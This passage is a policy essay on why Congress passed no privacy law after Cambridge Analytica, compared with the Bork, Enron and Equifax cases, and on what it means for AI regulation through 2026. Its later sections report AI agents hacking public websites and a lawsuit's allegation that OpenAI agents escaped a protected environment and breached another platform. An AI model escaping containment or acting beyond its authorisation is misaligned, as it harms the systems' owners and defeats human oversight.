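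This fits what happened outside Washington. Mactaggart had a finished text, signatures and a deadline when the scandal reached California. British ministers had a data-protection bill in Parliament that they could amend. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR. Rossi found that the revelations tripled newspaper attention to internet privacy in the five largest EU countries and let campaigners push for stronger rules in the European Parliament. In March 2018, Congress had no bill that both parties had agreed on.

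By July 2022 Congress had a privacy bill that had passed committee 53 to 2, but that bill failed as well. According to Signé, some later scholars have adapted Kingdon's theory to such cases by separating an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, from a "decision window", in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal becomes law. This distinction fits the 2022 bill, but it comes close to restating that the bill was blocked without explaining why. Signé reports a related criticism, that the framework is so flexible that it is hard to test.

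Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", sudden and harmful events, such as oil spills, that draw attention to a problem. His definition requires the harm to fall on a particular place or community and the public to learn of the event at the same time as policymakers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal does not meet this definition, because its harm was spread across tens of millions of people and The Guardian had reported much of the story in 2015. Birkland also found that focusing events do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change. An opportunity is more likely when the causes and harms are clear and organised groups are ready to act.

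Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, use a broader definition of scandal that includes corporate scandals. They surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and later had some of them read news coverage of Cambridge Analytica. In all four countries, those who read it became more supportive of regulating technology companies and thought the issue more important. Anger accounted for part of the change. People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to take political action over it.

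This is good evidence that scandal coverage can change opinions, but the participants read a long article because researchers gave it to them. A real voter might skip it, or forget it by election day. The experiment also can't show how politicians respond to the opinions it measured. Culpepper and colleagues cite California's privacy law and two large EU laws on digital companies as signs that governments have begun to act. California's law is a fair example, but the evidence that the scandal caused the EU laws is much weaker.

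Antoine (2023), in *The politicisation of internet privacy regulation*, studied who takes part in debates about privacy rules, a step between public attention and new rules. She collected 2,100 news articles, spanning 20 years, about technical standards and guidelines from four internet bodies. She found that events such as the September 11 attacks, Snowden's revelations and Cambridge Analytica brought in people beyond the technology companies that usually dominate these debates. She did not study whether the rules then changed, and a debate with more participants can be harder to settle.

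### Who gains, who pays and who complains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A privacy law gives a small benefit to almost everyone and puts much of the cost on companies that depend on data. Those companies have good reason to contest the details of a privacy bill, while most users have little reason to follow it.

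He thought such laws could still pass if an energetic campaigner used a scandal to rouse the public. His example was Ralph Nader, whose campaign for safer cars led to a federal law in 1966, months after General Motors admitted having him investigated. Mactaggart did this in California. Markey, Blumenthal and Schatz tried to do the same in Congress, but they had nothing like his ballot measure to force a compromise.

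In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz proposed a theory of how Congress supervises government agencies. As Magazinnik summarises it in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Congress can use "police patrols", actively looking for problems, or "fire alarms", letting citizens and interest groups find problems and complain. Members of Congress prefer fire alarms because patrols take time, and because they learn from complaints what their voters care about and can take credit for responding.

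The theory explains the timing of the 2018 hearings well. Congress paid little attention to how the FTC was enforcing its order against Facebook until the newspapers raised the alarm. It also explains why a hearing might be enough for many members, who got the credit without having to vote.

McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress would not neglect oversight, because it takes little effort to rely on others to raise the alarm. That conclusion looks too optimistic here. The friends of Kogan's quiz-takers could not complain because they did not know their data had been collected, and Congress did not respond when The Guardian raised the alarm in 2015. A right for individuals to sue would have been another kind of alarm, but Republicans and business groups strongly opposed it.

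### Robert Bork's video rentals

On September 25, 1987, Washington City Paper, a free weekly, published a list of 146 videos that Judge Robert Bork's family had rented. President Reagan had nominated Bork to the Supreme Court, and the Senate was holding hearings on him. A clerk at Bork's local video shop had given the list to a reporter. The list was harmless, with many films directed by Alfred Hitchcock or starring Cary Grant.

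Members of both parties were appalled, partly because they rented videos too. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat who opposed Bork's nomination, said it was nobody's business what Bork or he watched at home. Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on November 5, 1988, just over 13 months after the article. Except in limited circumstances, the Act bars video shops from revealing a customer's rentals without the customer's consent, and it lets customers sue for at least $2,500. It also leaves stricter state laws in place. Congress was later divided over whether general privacy bills should allow private lawsuits and stricter state laws, both of which it had accepted in 1988.

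The Act required little of anyone powerful, however, and the video shops' trade association supported it. Shops could still give marketers their customers' names and the kinds of films they liked, unless the customers objected. An early version also covered library records, but senators dropped that provision after failing to agree on how law enforcement should get access. Congress could also copy the similar rules it had passed for cable television in 1984.

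### Enron

Enron, an energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Its shares had fallen from about $90 to less than $1 in 16 months. Employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved Enron's books, had shredded Enron-related documents.

The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. A stricter one from Senator Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, faced stronger opposition. Then, on June 25, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion in false accounting. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 within three weeks, and President George W. Bush signed the final Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. It created a regulator for auditors, stopped them from selling most consulting services to companies they audited,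 and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

Many of these ideas were old. The SEC had tried in 2000 to restrict auditors' consulting work, but the accounting firms and their allies in Congress had forced it to compromise. After Arthur Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice in June 2002, the firms had far less influence. Business lobbies were divided, as the Business Roundtable supported the tougher bill and the Chamber of Commerce fought it. Legislators faced an election in November, many voters had lost money in the stock market, and 71 of the 100 senators had received donations linked to Enron.

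### Equifax

On September 7, 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax announced that hackers had stolen data on 143 million Americans, a figure later revised to about 147 million. The hackers had exploited a known software flaw that the company had failed to fix. The breach was more dangerous than the loss of Facebook page likes because the files included Social Security numbers and birth dates, which thieves can use to borrow money in someone else's name.

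Equifax's chief executive resigned and testified to several committees in October. That same month, the Senate voted to repeal a federal rule, not yet in force, that would have stopped financial companies from using contracts to block customers from joining class actions. Vice President Mike Pence broke the 50–50 tie. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed automatic fines for credit-reporting companies that lost people's data. They said Equifax would have owed at least $1.5 billion under their bill, which never got a vote.

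In May 2018, a law that mainly loosened rules for banks also made credit freezes free nationwide. A freeze stops lenders from opening new accounts in a person's name. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims that federal agencies and most states had brought under existing laws.

### What separates the cases

| | Bork, 1987 | Enron, 2001 | Equifax, 2017 | Cambridge Analytica, 2018 |
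|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a proposal ready? | Yes, a close model in cable law | Mostly, after years of debate about auditors | Several bills, but no agreement | No agreed bill until 2022 |
| Did legislators feel threatened? | Yes, in their private lives | Yes, at the next election | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| How visible was the harm? | One family's rentals in print | Lost jobs and savings | Stolen numbers, but few losses anyone could trace | People disputed whether there was any |
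| How united was the industry? | United in support | Divided and discredited | Mostly united against liability | Mostly united on preemption and lawsuits |
| What did Congress pass? | A narrow law in 13 months | A broad law in eight months | Free credit freezes in eight months | No general law in eight years |

The publication of Judge Robert Bork's video rentals led to a stronger law than the theft of Equifax's data on nearly half the population did, so the number of victims cannot be what matters most. The Equifax files probably included many members of Congress, so personal exposure isn't enough to produce legislation either. The Bork story was more threatening because any reporter or opponent could expose a particular senator in the same way. After Cambridge Analytica, legislators had less reason to see themselves as victims, because their own campaigns used voter data and Ted Cruz had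 been one of the firm's clients.

Organised supporters helped reform pass after Enron. Investors include pension funds and other large institutions, which wanted company accounts they could trust and had the money to lobby for reform. They were therefore more evenly matched with the reform's opponents than James Q. Wilson's theory would suggest. Facebook users whose page likes were passed to Cambridge Analytica had only a few privacy groups to speak for them.

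Control of committees also mattered. Sarbanes ran the committee that handled his bill, whereas the Democrats who wrote most of the privacy bills of 2018 were in the minority in both chambers. Divided government does not rule out legislation, since the Bork and Enron laws both passed under a Republican president when Democrats controlled at least one chamber.

WorldCom gave Congress a second shock just as interest in Enron was fading, but repeated shocks don't always lead to legislation. Neither of two incidents disclosed in 2018 led to a federal law. Facebook disclosed in September that attackers had broken into accounts, and later put the number at about 30 million. Google's flaw became public ten days after Facebook's disclosure.

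Partisanship is another possible explanation. Culpepper and Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that corporate scandals can mobilise the public against business power (discussed in Grossmann 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*). In a review, Karpf notes that this applies particularly to scandals that do not fit existing party divisions. Bork and Enron fit this description fairly well. But Cambridge Analytica had worked for Trump, so many Democrats saw the scandal as part of how he won, and many Republicans saw it as an excuse for his opponent's defeat. However, Equifax had no such connection and still led to very little legislation, so partisanship can't be the whole explanation.

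These four cases cannot show which of these factors matters most, because the cases differ in too many ways and Congress became much more polarised between 1988 and 2018. They are also all famous, while many other scandals produced no law and have been forgotten, so the comparison cannot show how often scandals lead to legislation.

Although it is only one case, Cambridge Analytica shows that intense publicity, a well-known company and a chief executive who says he accepts regulation do not guarantee a federal law. It also provides direct evidence about particular decisions, such as Pelosi's stated reason for opposing the 2022 bill. It cannot show that public pressure on technology firms usually fails, or that Congress would have acted if one of the conditions in the table had been different.

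### Was Congress right to wait?

Some people make a reasonable case that Congress was right not to rush. In the summer of 2018 nobody knew how much harm Cambridge Analytica had done, and a law based on the claim that it had swung an election would have addressed the wrong problem.

Congress did pass an internet law that spring, but it is not an encouraging example. The Senate approved FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking that Facebook supported, by 97 votes to 2 on March 21, 2018, the day Zuckerberg first apologised. Websites closed their personal ad sections to avoid liability, and sex workers said they had lost a safer way to screen clients. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision.

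Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2005 that Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley in a panic, adopting old proposals without checking whether research supported them. The SEC had estimated that the law's rules on internal financial controls would cost an average company about $91,000 a year. A survey of large companies put the first-year cost at $4.4 million. Small companies found the rules especially burdensome, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted many of them from the most expensive part.

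Privacy rules can favour large companies for the same reason. Zuckerberg told Congress that a company with Facebook's resources could comply with regulation more easily than a start-up. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the GDPR took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the supplier market became more concentrated as Google gained ground on its smaller rivals. Haste did not cause this, since the EU had spent four years writing the GDPR and gave companies two more to prepare. Congress could have produced the same effect even if it had legislated slowly, and exempting small firms would have been a better solution than delay.

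The other argument for restraint is that existing law worked, since both the FTC and New Mexico used it to win very large penalties. But their cases depended heavily on Facebook having misled people, so the same laws would be much less useful against a company that published an accurate notice and then collected the same data. The cases were also slow, with New Mexico's judgment coming more than eight years after the scandal.

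Caution is therefore a better defence of what Congress did in 2018 than of what it has done since. Caution also doesn't explain very well why the 2022 bill failed, since Pelosi and Cantwell held it up because they wanted a stronger one.

Congress could also have passed a short statute, as narrow as the video law, requiring apps to get consent from each person whose data they took, including their users' friends. Facebook had told developers in 2014 that it would work this way, so the rule would have been a small burden on the company. It would also have stopped any other large platform from bringing friend permissions back.

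## What have lawmakers drawn from the episode in dealing with AI companies?

Since at least May 2023, many senators in both parties have said that Congress acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with artificial intelligence (AI). By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI law. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, a dispute that had also hindered the privacy bills.

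Lawmakers draw their lesson about AI companies from social media as a whole, not only from Cambridge Analytica. When senators listed what had gone wrong with social media, they talked more about harm to children than about personal data.

### A friendlier hearing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after the company released its chatbot ChatGPT. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had confronted Zuckerberg with the terms of Kogan's app in 2018. Blumenthal began by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and another AI program had read in a copy of his voice. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real, according to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*.

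Dick Durbin said the government had left online platforms alone when they were new, and he was unhappy with the result. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pointed out that Congress had never passed a national privacy law that AI rules could build on.

Zuckerberg had accepted regulation in principle in 2018, but Facebook's written answers contained no proposals. Altman, by contrast, suggested that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That would have put the burden on OpenAI, although licensing can also protect established companies from newcomers.

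The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that senators were polite, whereas they had questioned social media executives harshly at earlier hearings. John Kennedy, who had told Zuckerberg that his user agreement "sucks", asked Altman whether he would be interested in working for a new AI regulator.

The subcommittee avoided some weaknesses of the 2018 format. It swore in its witnesses, gave each senator seven minutes rather than five, and invited Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, to testify alongside Altman. Marcus's presence helped at least once. When Blumenthal asked Altman for his "biggest nightmare" and suggested it might be unemployment, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus told the senators that Altman had not given his real answer. Blumenthal then asked Altman again, and he said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

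Other answers were no more binding than Zuckerberg's. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked about AI systems that would use personal data to capture people's attention. Altman said OpenAI was not building profiles of its users and "wouldn't have an ad-based business model". In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

### What became of the proposals

Congress did not create a licensing system. Blumenthal and Hawley included one in a framework they published in September 2023, but by then they were willing to go further than most of their colleagues. Altman later turned against the idea, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

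By September 2026, Blumenthal and Hawley were still asking for a vote, now on a bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had recently hacked into public websites. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the employees spoke out.

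Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess and said Congress should not "smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Democrats may find it easier to investigate than to legislate. In August, as the minority party, House Democrats had to ask Johnson to bring in AI chief executives to testify about the hacking (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks*, 2026). From January 3, 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and can issue subpoenas themselves. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is already tracking the inquiries Democrats have announced.

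In a November letter to two colleagues about the race for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI with its own power and resources (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). A permanent staff that could demand documents and keep asking questions would address much of what went wrong in the April 2018 hearings.

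### The states and preemption

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter ban, then turned against it and sponsored the amendment to remove it. Congress had still not passed a privacy law, and she said it should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy.

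Supporters tried to revive the ban in a defence bill at the end of the year and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stayed in force unless a judge struck them down.

California had passed the best known of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. SB 53 addresses a weakness in Zuckerberg's promise to investigate apps by making companies legally responsible for carrying out the plans they publish. But each company still writes its own plan, so it can choose to promise little.

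Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft federal bill in June 2026. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks much like California's. The draft also adopts California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

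This draft is a better offer to the states than the 2025 ban because it contains actual duties and its preemption would expire. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs an AI policy group, still objected that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Consumer advocates had made the same argument about privacy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it offered enough to justify preemption.

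In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

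### Old consumer law and new defendants

Agencies and plaintiffs have turned to the kind of law they used against Facebook. Around the time of Altman's 2023 testimony, federal agencies were already promising to apply existing consumer-protection law to harmful AI products, according to Fortune (2023). Connecticut passed an AI law in May 2026 but relies on its older unfair trade practices act to enforce it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

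On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (the most advanced ones). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and does not mention AI.

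Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. It also alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment in July 2026 and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

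New Mexico won its case against Meta by showing that Facebook had given people reassurances its own staff knew were false. The AI companies' statements in this lawsuit are warnings, so it is hard to accuse the companies of hiding the danger. The plaintiffs therefore treat the statements as admissions that the companies are knowingly doing something unsafe. For that argument to succeed, a court would have to decide that building the technology is itself unlawful or unfair, which is a much larger step than deciding that a promise was false.

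The plaintiffs face other difficulties. Private parties who sue under this law must have lost money or property, although California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice. Judges can also decline such a case if it would require them to set complex economic policy. Only public officials can collect civil penalties under the law, so the nonprofits could not win a penalty like the $25 billion one in New Mexico's privacy case. They could win an order changing the companies' conduct, which New Mexico has not yet obtained. No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

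Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman is closer to New Mexico's. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that they misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, in breach of the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices. Among other things, it wants the court to restrict how OpenAI collects children's data, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

### Is AI like social media?

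Altman rejected the comparison at the 2023 hearing. When Amy Klobuchar asked him about false election information, he replied, "this is not social media. This is different." He called ChatGPT a "single player experience", in which one person produces something and can check or change it before anyone else sees it. He said OpenAI could refuse some requests and watch for people generating misleading posts in bulk.

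Altman had an obvious reason to distinguish his company from Facebook, but he was right that a chatbot does not spread content the way a social network does. His argument is less relevant to Cambridge Analytica, where Facebook could not control what outsiders did with its data and did not keep its promises. The argument is also dated, because he described GPT-4 as a tool over which people had "a great deal of control", whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents acted without anyone telling them to.

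Others compare AI to technologies other than social media. Hawley wondered in 2023 whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Hickenlooper wants to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. The airplane comparison suggests stricter rules than the social media one, because regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI like a weapon. They think that trying to restrict who can have powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies, and that society should focus on withstanding misuse.

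Ted Cruz accepts the comparison with the internet but draws the opposite lesson. At the hearing he chaired in May 2025, he credited light regulation in the 1990s for America's lead in technology.

Several differences could affect whether Congress acts:

| How AI differs from Facebook in 2018 | Why this could help binding rules | Why it could hinder them |
|---|---|---|
| People argued about many of the harms in advance | Congress can act before businesses depend on a risky practice | Opponents can dismiss predictions |
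| National security is at stake | Both parties take cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously | Many politicians fear falling behind China |
| Several companies compete | A common rule stops a careless rival from gaining an advantage | Foreign rivals may be outside the rule |
| Companies have published safety commitments | Legislators can require companies to keep them | Politicians can let companies police themselves |

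The first difference mostly hindered legislation in 2023, when senators were discussing things that had not happened, but it is less of an obstacle now. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote in September 2026 that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. A hacked website is also easier to recognise as harm than a copied list of page likes.

National security concerns probably make narrow rules more likely, such as required tests of whether AI models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Congress passed its 2024 laws on TikTok and foreign data sales largely because of fears about foreign governments. The same concerns make it harder to pass laws that would slow AI development. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves partly because he wants to stay ahead of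 China.

Competition between AI developers seems to be a reason to prefer a general law. The FTC could put Facebook under its own order, but an order against one AI developer would leave its rivals free to continue. Some chief executives have said they would support slowing down, and a company that means this has good reason to want the same rule for everyone. It may still fight over the details, as technology companies did over privacy.

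AI companies' safety commitments have so far helped states more than Congress. California could turn an existing practice into a legal duty, which is easier than inventing a new one. In Washington, commitments have often substituted for legislation. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up government reviews of new frontier models, but companies can choose whether to take part. Even Blumenthal said in 2023 that the industry did not have to wait for Congress and that he hoped it would act voluntarily. Three years later, he and Hawley wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".
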